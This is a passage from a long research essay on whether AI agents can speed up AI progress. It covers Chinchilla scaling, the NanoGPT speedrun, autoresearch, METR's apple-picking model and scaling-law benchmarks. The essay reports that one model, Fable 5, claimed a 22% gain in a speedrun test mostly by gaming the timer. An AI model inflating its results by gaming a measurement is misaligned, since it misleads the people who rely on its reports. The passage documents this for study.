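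The ablations are limited in a different way, because they cover only changes the field later adopted. They leave out tricks that looked good in small models and then failed in large ones, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### A gain that small tests would miss

Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and training data is a better example for the judgement view. The figures below come from a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived. They show the factor by which Chinchilla's split reduces the compute needed to match the loss of a model trained with Kaplan's split, and the difference in loss when both use the same compute.

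| Training compute, FLOPs | Compute saving | Difference in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.5 times | 0.16 |
| 10^18 | 1.07 times | 0.02 |
| 10^19 | 1.01 times | less than 0.002 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 times | 0.03 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 times | 0.06 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 times | 0.09 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 times | 0.11 |

At 10^19 FLOPs, the two rules lead to nearly the same model, and ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide the difference. At 10^23, following Kaplan's rule wastes most of the compute. These comparisons use DeepMind's published coefficients. With the corrected coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, the saving is about fourfold at 10^23 and still negligible at 10^19.

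A method with a steeper curve could even look harmful at small scale. Given the exponents above, the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. A new design whose advantage grew just as fast, but which only broke even at 10^18 FLOPs, would look six times worse than the existing method at 10^16 and about 36 times better at 10^22.

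*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author has no experience of training language models, suggests two reasons why nobody corrected Kaplan's rule until 2022. The mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it took expensive experiments. If the main reason was that the mistake mattered little, the field can often wait until such a gain matters and find it then. If the main reason was the expense, someone had to decide that the experiments were worth paying for. The Chinchilla team's 400-odd training runs suggest that the expense was an important reason.

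### How scaling laws shorten the feedback loop

The main reply to the judgement view is that researchers can compare methods at several small budgets instead of guessing from one small test. They train the old and new methods at each budget, fit a curve to each method's results, and check which curve falls faster. The imaginary design above would be six times worse than the old method at 10^16 FLOPs, 2.4 times worse at 10^17, and level with it at 10^18. A researcher who saw only the first result would drop the design, but one who saw all three would want to run a larger test.

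Testing at several scales can take little compute. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100s, an older type of data-center chip. The LSTM and transformer exponents differed by 0.026, and the margin of error on each fit was at most 0.001. Porian and colleagues predicted roughly the right size for Chinchilla from runs that used a tiny fraction of its compute. An agent that routinely tested at several scales could make the same comparisons without unusual intuition.

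Growing compute also makes some good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a margin that would be hard to miss. A company with a larger cluster can therefore manage with less research taste, at least for methods whose advantage grows with scale.

The reply is convincing for methods that somebody has already proposed and whose benefit changes smoothly with compute. For these methods, a measurement that takes hours or days can replace much of what looks like long-horizon judgement. Choosing which methods to test on a scaling ladder still takes judgement, but a wrong choice wastes far less compute than a failed large run.

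Extrapolating from small runs is much less reliable when something changes beyond the tested range. For example, comparing the Chinchilla and Kaplan scaling rules at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs would have shown Chinchilla's advantage shrinking to almost nothing, a misleading trend for larger budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this error by including isoFLOP runs at budgets well above 10^19 FLOPs.

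The formula can also fail outside the range it was fitted to. *A laundry list for AI research* warns that the usual power law fits worse as the number of tokens per parameter rises, with loss falling more slowly than predicted. Large runs can also break in ways that small ones don't. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* describes a numerical error that made a sum of many small gradients, the signals used to update the model, wrong by a factor of ten. A practitioner quoted there expects new problems of this kind at each new scale, which a curve fitted to successful small runs would not predict.

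### When changes affect one another

A ladder measures one combination of changes at a time. With 20 possible changes there are more than a million combinations, which is too many to test, so researchers usually have to test changes separately or in small groups and hope that the gains hold when the changes are combined.

Gains measured separately often carry over only in part when they are combined. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains between their LSTM and their modern transformer and got 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. A team can avoid this error by running a ladder for the whole combination, but if the result is disappointing, the team then has to find out which part is responsible.

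Interactions aren't always a serious problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, better data increased efficiency 12.0-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. In a grid of seven recipes and seven datasets, the sum of the separate recipe and data effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. An agent could therefore test most data improvements without redesigning the model. Patel and Han caution, though, that careful data selection may matter less in large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text.

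Tuning is harder to separate from the method. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale a transformer using the SGD optimizer with batches of more than 128 sequences, but they cite later work in which the right settings nearly closed the gap with Adam, a newer optimizer. They also admit that better tuning might improve their LSTM curve. A ladder run with poor settings can give a precise estimate of the wrong slope. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* makes the same point about scaling as a whole, arguing that a larger model helps only if the training objective, data, architecture, optimizer and infrastructure are all good enough. An early researcher could have tried a bigger model, seen little benefit and blamed its size when the optimizer was at fault. Agents could help by trying far more settings than a person would, although each trial still uses compute.

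The reply is weakest for reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the past two years. If a small model almost never succeeds, there is little to reinforce. Forethought knows of no study that cleanly plots the efficiency gain from this training against compute, and the result also depends on the earlier stages of training. A ladder of training runs that starts below the scale where the method works would show a flat line, and somebody would have to decide whether to pay for a larger run anyway.

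## The view that progress is mostly short-horizon iteration

The opposite view starts from AI researchers' everyday work. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues that most AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. He says researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. Occasionally someone has an idea as important as the transformer, but he thinks most of the work is engineering, much of which he says agents already do well. He therefore expects that even fairly uncreative systems could push AI forward.

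Anthropic makes the same case and uses the same Edison quote about inspiration and perspiration, so the two opinions are hardly independent. The company adds that its agents would matter even if they never acquired good research taste, because people could spend most of their time setting directions and each person would steer far more work than before.

Neither Clark nor Anthropic holds the pure form of the view, in which judgement hardly matters. Clark thinks progress would be slower without novel insights. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, he says the evidence that AI contributes at the frontier of science is thin. Anthropic still counts research taste as a human advantage.

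Both also describe what researchers spend most of their time on, which may not produce most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers alone produced 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023. Small steps could take up nearly all of researchers' time and still account for a minority of the progress. To check this, we need a case where someone recorded every step.

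### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best such case is a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, falls to 3.28. The fastest training code holds the record. Contestants may change almost anything, including the architecture, optimizer and batch size, but not the text. Because loss varies by chance from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target at a significance level of 1%.

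The starting point was Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes to train. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. By early 2025, the time had fallen 15-fold and the number of training tokens about 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. So the early gains came mainly from needing less text to reach the same loss.

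In April 2026 Manish Shetty of METR went through the code behind each record, with help from an AI coding agent, and sorted the records by how deep the idea was:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Using a library or tuning a setting | Upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the batch size in three phases during training |
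| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected borrowing from another field | Looking up extra information for each pair of neighbouring tokens |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer |

He also sorted them by where the idea came from:

| Origin | Meaning | Example | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Taken directly from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a faster way to compute attention | 6.7 times |
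| Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | Links from early layers to late ones, a pattern from computer vision | 3.0 times |
| Invented | The core idea began in the contest | Muon | 1.6 times |

METR credits shallow and moderate changes together with roughly 21x of the 31x speedup. Because speedups multiply, this is more than two-thirds of the progress. For example, record 2 cut the training time from 45 minutes to 31.4, and record 12 cut it from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. Each made training 1.43 times as fast, although record 2 saved 13.6 minutes and record 12 saved only 2.2. Together they made it about twice as fast.

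The speedups by origin follow this rule. Their product is 32, which matches 31 apart from rounding, while their sum is 11. If METR computed the factor of 21 in the same way, deep and breakthrough ideas contributed the remaining factor of 1.5. This is plausible given the record times, which show that Muon sped up training by a factor of 1.26 and the links between early and late layers by 1.08, for a combined 1.37. That leaves a factor of about 1.1 for all the other deep ideas. In that case, shallow and moderate changes account for about 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage gains count equally.

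One person sorted the records into these classes, and somebody else would classify a few differently. But the depth of a change was clearly a poor guide to how much time it saved. Upgrading PyTorch cut the time by 8%, about as much as adding the links borrowed from computer vision, which Cunningham and Shetty list among the contest's deep contributions.

### How small the steps were

The contest fits the iteration view less neatly in its first months. Five of the early records each cut the time by more than a fifth, and together they made training five times as fast. That is nearly half of the whole 31-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. They were:

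- a better learning rate combined with rotary embeddings
- Muon
- a bundle of known changes to the architecture
- a bundle of shortcuts between layers and adjustments to training
- FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for computing attention efficiently

Only Muon was an invention. The others required competence and a good knowledge of the literature, and two of them combined several smaller changes.

Later records brought much smaller gains. The first 20 cut the time from 45 minutes to just under three, and the next 57 halved it, at an average of about 1.3% each. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from one stretch of 2025, with rough estimates of the time each saved. The largest saving was about four seconds and the smallest about half a second. Ten were changes to the model or its training, and six were engineering changes, such as fetching data in the background.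 Hardly any of them would merit a paper, but together they cut the record time by a fifth, even though many people had already worked on it.

This is the kind of progress that the iteration view predicts. It takes about 70 gains of 1% to double the speed of training.

### Where the ideas came from

A shallow change can depend on someone else's deep work. Adopting FlexAttention mostly meant moving the code to a new library, and METR counts it among the shallow and moderate contributions. But the library is sophisticated, and its developers had already done the hard part. An agent could have made the switch within days of the library's release in 2024, but no number of experiments would have let it do so a year earlier, when the library didn't exist.

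Imported ideas account for more than half of the contest's gain on a logarithmic scale. METR describes the early records as largely catching up with published research. This makes them limited evidence about the leading laboratories, because a company that already uses the published methods has fewer such ideas left to import.

The later records are a better comparison. A third of them came from ideas the contestants invented, compared with one of the first 20. Without Muon, the 1.6x gain from invented ideas falls to about 1.27x, which is roughly a third of the later progress on a logarithmic scale. Muon's share of the earlier progress was only 9%. New ideas mattered more once the contestants had used up most of the easy imports, although adaptation and tuning still supplied most of the gain.

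The contest also leaves out some of the changes that mattered most in the past. It started from a transformer, so its results don't include the gain from inventing that architecture. Contestants can't change the data either, and Patel and Han found that better data had done more for small models than better training recipes. The speedrun shows that small steps dominate within a settled design, but not how much of the field's progress happens within such designs.

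### Muon, a deep idea from a fast loop

Muon is the clearest counterexample to the claim that shallow changes are enough. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. The raw update for a matrix tends to be strong in a few directions and weak in all the others, so the model learns slowly in the weak ones. In mathematical terms, the update G can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ

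where U and V hold the directions and S holds the strength of each. Muon replaces G with something close to U Vᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal.

Calculating this exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales the strengths to at most 1 and then applies a short formula five times, using only matrix multiplication and addition. Each round changes a strength s to

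3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

After five rounds, strengths of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.71 and 0.68, so the ninefold gap almost disappears. Jordan reports that in this contest, models trained with Muon learned about 1.5 times as much from each training example, while Muon added less than 2% to the running time.

It came from both theory and quick experiments. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had proposed this way of evening out the strengths in a theoretical paper, and Bernstein sent Jordan a draft. Jordan and his collaborators worked out much of the rest by trial and error in another speed contest, for image classifiers. They found, for example, that the strengths don't need to be exactly equal, so they could choose coefficients that quickly bring them close to equal without ever converging. An agent could plausibly have done that part, but seeing that the theory might lead to a fast optimizer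 was a different kind of contribution.

Muon then spread to models thousands of times larger. Cunningham and Shetty list Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, and GLM-4.5, with 355 billion, among the models trained with it. Muon accounts for only about 7% of the speedrun's gain on a logarithmic scale, yet it is probably the most valuable thing the contest has produced. Adding up speedups within one contest therefore undervalues ideas that prove useful elsewhere.

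It also weakens the judgement view, because a test lasting less than half an hour was enough to show that Muon was promising. Developers still needed a large run before trusting it to train a trillion-parameter model.

### Do the gains survive at larger scale?

The contest uses very little compute. By the C ≈ 6ND shortcut, the record run of early 2025 used about 5 × 10^17 FLOPs, roughly a millionth of Gopher's training compute. Jordan agrees that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the model. His example is logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's raw scores for the next token can become. Tightening that limit from 30 to 15 was enough by itself to set a record, cutting the time by 5%.

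He has tested the question directly, though only once and at modest scale. In October 2024 he took the contest's code and enlarged the model to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's own reproduction. The code therefore cut the cost by a factor of 2.5 for the larger model, compared with a speedup of about 3.4 to 3.8 times for the small one at that point. Cost and speed are different measures, but the comparison suggests that most, but not all, of the benefit survived a twelvefold increase in size.

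Many of the improvements also carried over to nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chat models cheaply. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy traces many of nanochat's latest gains to the speedrun. Nanochat is also small-scale, so this is evidence that the tricks work in other code, but much weaker evidence that they work for the largest models.

### Autoresearch

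Karpathy also tried out autoresearch on nanochat, with an agent in place of the crowd of contestants. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. Each five-minute run produces one score, which measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. If the score improves, the agent builds on the change. Otherwise it restores the old code. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour.

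The agent kept 20 of its roughly 700 changes. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger, though still fairly small, model and measured the 11% gain there. The training time needed to reach GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

That averages out at about 0.6% for every 35 experiments, which took the agent three hours on one chip.

The search used about 58 chip-hours. On the eight-chip machine that Karpathy uses for nanochat, the improved code saves about 1.8 chip-hours per training run, so it takes about 33 runs to save more compute than the search used. If the same changes helped a run costing millions of dollars, that run alone would save more than enough. The economic case for cheap iteration therefore depends on how well small gains carry over to larger runs, which is also the main question in the judgement view.

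A rule that keeps every measured improvement will also keep some that are due to luck. Cunningham and Shetty note that the successful edits included changing the random seed, which affects the chance variation in a run but not the method. Measuring the edits' combined effect on a larger model partly guards against this. Most of the other edits they mention were adjustments to constants. Karpathy called the changes "real" but found the agents "cagey" when he wanted more open-ended ideas.

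### Systems that search for faster code

Iteration has worked especially well for kernels, the pieces of code that carry out a particular calculation on a chip. A program can check within seconds whether a new kernel gives the right answer and how long it takes. Cunningham and Shetty report two prominent results:

- AlphaEvolve, a Google system from 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs and builds on the versions that score best. It made a key kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers, which freed 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.
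- TTT-Discover, from January 2026, keeps training the model on the problem while it searches. It beat the best human versions of a kernel used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of training that uses it, so a 23% gain there shortens the whole run by much less. But companies at this scale spend so much on computing that even a 0.7% gain from better scheduling saves a lot of money, and the savings continue for as long as they use the method.

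Agents have also quickly become much better at this work. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small language model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting program evidently had a lot of room for improvement, so this result doesn't show that code already tuned by experts could be sped up as much.

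METR (2026) warns that reports like those on AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover are biased towards successes and hard to compare with human effort. The same is true of the speedrun, where people and agents publish records but say little about failed attempts. Autoresearch is unusual because we also know about the roughly 680 changes that didn't work.

### The agents' own records

By April 2026, four of the speedrun's 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One, from the company Hiverge, improved how the eight chips share work and cut the time by about 1.2%. Another, from Intology's agent Locus, merged two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9%. A third made better use of the chip's memory. The last, from an agent called Station, changed the learning rate and started training on shorter passages. Station also found that the software had been silently ignoring one of the settings,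 a bug the human contestants had missed for months.

METR rates all four records as shallow or moderate, and none as invented. Four records are far too few to show whether agents are less inventive than people. A third of the later records were inventions, so four picked at random would include none about one time in five. Hiverge's and Locus's gains were also close to the average size for that period. Nobody outside the teams knows how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much compute the search used.

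Later results come from a track of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that beat the human record on this track, mostly by tuning and combining known methods. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared 18 models on the same track and found that nearly all of them came up with similar ideas. The stronger models experimented more carefully, repeating borderline tests and returning to rejected ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker models gave up on an idea after a single noisy run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Even short-horizon iteration therefore takes some judgement, but an agent can find out within hours whether that judgement was good.

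## The view that agents take the easy gains and then stall

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, think an agent that speeds up a training program over one weekend is more likely to have found most of the improvements it can than to do as well again the next weekend. In their apple-picking model of April 2026, the possible improvements to a program are apples on a tree. An agent is a fast, cheap robot that reaches only the lower branches, while people pick slowly but can reach the whole tree. After the robot's first round, a second brings in very little, and the high apples are left for people to pick.

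### How the model works

The agent's height, λ, lies between 0 and 1. If the gains lie evenly over the tree, λ is also the share of them that the agent can reach. The amounts spent on agents and people are x_A and x_H, and r_A and r_H are the rates at which each finds gains. The share of gains remaining is

λ e^(−r_A x_A − r_H x_H) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term is the low gains, which both agents and people can find. The second is the high gains, which only people can find. With enough money, people alone would eventually find nearly all the gains, but agents alone would always leave at least a fraction 1 − λ of them unfound.

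The best plan is to pay for agents until the next dollar would find just as much if it went to people, and then switch. The switch comes at an agent budget of

(1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

This holds only if λ r_A is greater than r_H. Otherwise people are better value from the start.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent can reach 60% of the gains, and that r_A is 1 per $1,000 and r_H is 0.1 per $1,000, so the agent finds low gains ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The formula gives ln(13.5) ≈ 2.6, or about $2,600.

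| Spending | Gains remaining |
|---|---|
| $2,600 on people | 77% |
| $2,600 on agents | 44% |
| $5,200 on people | 59% |
| $5,200 on agents | 40% |
| $2,600 on agents, then $2,600 on people | 34% |

The second $2,600 removes only 4 percentage points if it goes to agents, but 10 if it goes to people.

If the whole budget has to go to either agents or people, agents stay ahead until about $9,160, where either choice leaves 40% of the gains unrealized. Anyone free to use both would switch from agents back to people much earlier, at $2,600. Between those two budgets, agents are ahead only because of their fast start.

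### Jumps instead of a lasting speed-up

In many economic models of AI research, AI either makes every researcher more productive or adds more researchers, so progress speeds up and stays faster. In the apple-picking model, the agent's run instead causes one sudden drop in the remaining gains. Both before and after that run, $1,000 spent on people removes about 9.5% of whatever gains remain.

A new AI model that can find harder gains causes another drop in the gains remaining. If λ rose from 0.6 to 0.7 just after the switch, it would be worth spending about $1,470 on the new agent, which would cut the remaining gains from 44% to 33%. Then people would take over again. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than this, because companies release models often and people's discoveries give agents new things to improve. They also describe a version in which the gains that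 agents find help the next agents find harder ones.

Another consequence is that a second agent run adds less than a second person would. In the example, one $2,600 run achieves as much as $8,100 of human work. Two runs achieve as much as $9,100 of human work, while two people with $8,100 each would achieve $16,200 worth.

Earlier work by agents also reduces the share of remaining gains that later agents can find, because agents take the easy ones. People take gains of every difficulty, so their earlier work leaves that share unchanged. An agent will therefore look worse when tested on code that other agents have already improved than on code improved only by people.

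Cunningham (2026) points out in *Expenditure on Agents* that steeply diminishing returns mean a company may spend little on agents and still get a lot of value from them. In the example, stopping at the switch costs about $5,500 less than paying people to find the same gains.

### Why pre-training may be harder

How soon the stall comes depends mostly on how many of the gains are low. With the same rates as before, the model gives these results:

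| Share of gains the agent can reach | Switch to people at | Gains remaining at the switch | People-only budget overtakes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $810 | 89% | $1,840 |
| 60% | $2,600 | 44% | $9,160 |
| 90% | $4,390 | 11% | $23,000 |

Cunningham and Shetty depict most gains in pre-training as hard to reach, because slow, expensive tests may force people to rely on deep thought instead of trying many things. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and the software that runs a model, where each attempt is cheap. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) fits this pattern. Where progress was easy to verify, agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement.

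Expensive tests also take away most of the agent's price advantage. Suppose a person's time costs $1,000 for each idea tested and an agent's costs $100. If the test is nearly free, the same budget covers about ten times as many of the agent's ideas as the person's. If each test takes $10,000 of compute, the full cost per idea is $11,000 for the person and $10,100 for the agent, so the budget covers only 9% more of the agent's ideas. Even if those ideas were as likely to work as the person's, using the agent first would make sense only if it could reach at least about 92% of the gains. In such a field, an agent has to choose its tests better than people do, because it can't run many more of them.

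### What people pay for a 1% gain

The NanoGPT speedrun is a pre-training task small enough that a test takes less than two minutes. It also has a long record of human effort, so METR used it in July 2026 to compare what people and agents achieve for the same money.

Two prolific contributors told METR they had spent a total of 142 hours on six of their records, for speedups adding up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussion. For the six records, the model's estimates were well below the contributors' own, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1% for records since January 2025. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

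The early records had cost only about $200 per 1% gain, because contestants were mostly importing published methods. After that, the cost stayed surprisingly steady. A 1% gain took about as much work when training lasted a minute and a half as when it lasted three minutes. The contributors told METR that their tools and intuition got better while good ideas got harder to find, which is a plausible explanation.

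The apple-picking model assumes that people get steady proportional returns, but the evidence for this is thin. The language model's estimates of hours worked matched the contributors' memories poorly. For one record, it estimated about seven hours where the contributor remembered 40. METR itself doubts that returns would stay steady over a wider range. Contestants may also have been getting more help from AI over time, which could hide a rise in difficulty.

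The $2,500 figure is probably also too low, because it leaves out the research behind borrowed ideas and most of the time people spent thinking. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversations. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, which is more than the average total of 24 hours for the six records in the interviews.

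### What agents achieved for the same money

METR then gave six AI models one long run each, starting from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including both the agent and the chips. METR summarises each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. In the worked example above, the horizon would be $9,160.

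GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains were noise and vanished when METR measured the final code again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 of it would have sped up training by about 4%.

These results depend heavily on that price:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
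|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If the true human cost is well above $2,500, as the missing hours suggest, the agents did better than the headline figures imply. But the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks fitted too closely to the target loss, such as freezing part of the model once the loss was within 0.001 of it. He most liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by looking at where its training runs lost time.

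At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of work, which is less than the apple-picking post suggests. Cunningham and Shetty write in one place that agents could match about a week of professional labour on such problems, and in another around a month. Both are loose readings of the evidence in March 2026. METR's test was also hard, because record 78 already contained improvements made by agents.

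The setup wasted money too. Each agent had 32 H100 chips available all the time, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better setup to be much cheaper but doubts it would change the horizons much. The apple-picking model shows why that could be true. If the agent in the example found gains twice as fast per dollar, the switch would come at about $1,700 instead of $2,600, but the horizon would still be about $9,160, because only a taller agent would change it much.

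### Is there really a ceiling?

If an agent's reach had a fixed height, its progress would almost stop once it had taken the gains within reach. In the worked example, raising the agent's budget from $1,000 to $2,000 takes another 14 percentage points of the gains, but raising it from $4,000 to $8,000 takes only one more. Although METR describes the typical curve as L-shaped, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, well into the thousands of dollars. Their returns still diminished steeply. Each further 1% gain cost more than the last, whereas the price of a further 1% from people stays about the same.

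Cunningham separates the claim that agents have a lower ceiling than people from the claim that extra money helps agents less than it helps people at every level of spending. He considers the second more useful, since nobody can test what an agent would do with an enormous budget. METR's curves support the second claim better than the first.

Longer runs on the contest's other track, which counts training steps, also show agents slowing down without stopping. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, compared with a human record of 2,600. These gains come from the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

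| Model | Steps saved in the first 24 hours | Steps saved after that | Further running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 284 | 7.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 125 | 1.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 118 | 5.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 162 | 2.0 days |

Opus 4.8 saved more steps in its second and third days together than in its first. Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model, so these curves overstate how well the agents typically perform. The starting recipe also lacked many improvements that people had already found, which left many easy gains available. Even with these caveats, the results show that Opus 4.8 did not stall after the first day.

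The idea that newer models can find gains that earlier ones could not has better support. Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test based on a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Each model had five attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the best existing program. Fable 5 made it 7.6% faster, mainly by training on smaller images first, a method well known elsewhere but new to this contest. Its own scores showed a 22% gain, but most of that came from gaming the timer, for example by moving work to before the clock started.

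This case also shows that height involves more than having ideas. Opus 4.8 had listed the same method as a possibility but never tried it, wrongly believing that existing programs already used it.

### When one gain changes the others

In the model, finding one gain doesn't affect the chance of finding another, but in the step-counting contest it often did. Prime Intellect reports that Fable 5 found pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, removed two features that had produced its previous record because a newer change had made them useless.

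If gains interact like this, each deep idea from a person makes new easy gains possible. For example, a new optimizer has settings that need tuning, and an agent can do that easily. Agents would then have work to do after every human discovery, and their contribution would look more like a lasting speed-up than a single jump.

The lead on the optimizer track has already gone back and forth in this way. *The era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026) describes how people overtook Prime Intellect's agents and the company then restarted the agents from the newer human records. A day or two later, in May 2026, Prime Intellect reported that an agent held the record again, with 2,930 steps against 2,990 for people. By August the human record had fallen to 2,600. The apple-picking model would predict people's lead at that point, though some of them may have used agents too.

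### Teams and scarce compute

The model also leaves out people who use agents as assistants. If agents' help doubled the rate at which people find gains in the example, people would find 18% of the remaining gains with each $1,000 spent on them, instead of 9.5%. The speed-up would last as long as the help did, even if agents working alone still stalled.

The size of this effect is uncertain. METR cites self-reported productivity gains of about twofold in one of its own surveys and fourfold at Anthropic, though both reports include caveats. METR also cites evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI than without it. In a pilot published in November 2026, METR randomly assigned people to spend eight hours speeding up the same training script with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. This kind of comparison can show whether newer models help people more, but measuring the whole effect would also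 require a group working without AI.

The equation also omits compute, unless its rates include the cost of experiments, and it doesn't limit how many experiments can run at once. This hardly matters for people working on NanoGPT. The two contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. But at a company whose chips are all in use, an agent's experiment would displace someone else's. Agents could then stall earlier than the equation predicts, and hiring more people wouldn't necessarily help.

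### What would refute the stall

So far, the public record shows no lasting speed-up in this kind of work. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at seven long-running measures of progress in optimization, including NanoGPT, image classification and a chess program. As of August, none showed a clear acceleration, although the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply. This fits the view that each new model makes only a small gain on problems people have already worked on for years. But companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, and people have probably spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on optimization. METR calls the lack of acceleration a puzzle because some agents have beaten the best known results on optimization problems very cheaply.

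To refute the stall view, an agent would have to keep up with people as the budget grew. A large gain from a newer AI model would not be enough, because the apple-picking model predicts a jump whenever agents become more capable. On the NanoGPT speedrun, people would achieve about a 4% improvement for $10,000 and, if their returns stayed steady, about another 4% for the next $10,000. An agent would have to match both results, starting its second run from the code it had improved in the first. The gains would also have to hold up when re-measured and be good enough for the maintainer to accept. The newest models METR tested, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, fell well short of the first 4%. Its study did not include Fable 5 or Opus 5.

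If an agent did as well as people at every budget, there would be no expenditure horizon. METR (2026) suggests instead comparing the cost of reaching the same score with agents and with people. Matching people at every budget on several well-studied problems would be much stronger evidence than doing so on one, because a developer may have trained its model on any one of them. For the evidence to apply to pre-training, at least one of those problems would need tests so expensive that the agent could run only a few.

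## Can agents do scaling-law research?

Scaling-law research is nearly such a problem. Its large experiments are expensive, but anyone with records of past runs can check a prediction in seconds. Two related benchmarks use such records to test agents. In SLDBench, the agent gets all the data and has to find a formula that predicts larger runs. In SLDBench v2, it also has to choose which experiments to spend its budget on, and it does much worse.

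### Finding a formula when the data are given

Lin and colleagues introduced SLDBench in *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (2026). Its eight scenarios cover vocabulary size, the mix of training text, training on limited text, learning rate and batch size, mixture-of-experts models, fine-tuning, tasks where performance gets worse before it gets better, and a method that runs several altered copies of an input and combines the outputs.

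They also built SLDAgent, which starts with a power law and a standard routine for estimating its coefficients, then improves the formula and the fitting code together. Meng and colleagues write that, on the tasks tested, SLDAgent's laws extrapolated better than established laws devised by people.

It makes sense to search for both at once, because a good formula is useless if the program can't find its coefficients, as the bug in Hoffmann's third estimate showed. There is more evidence for this from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*. For each of six SLDBench scenarios, they took ten top-ranked formulas from the public leaderboard and refitted them all with one common routine. They scored each formula with R², which compares its squared errors on the test runs with those from always predicting the average test result:

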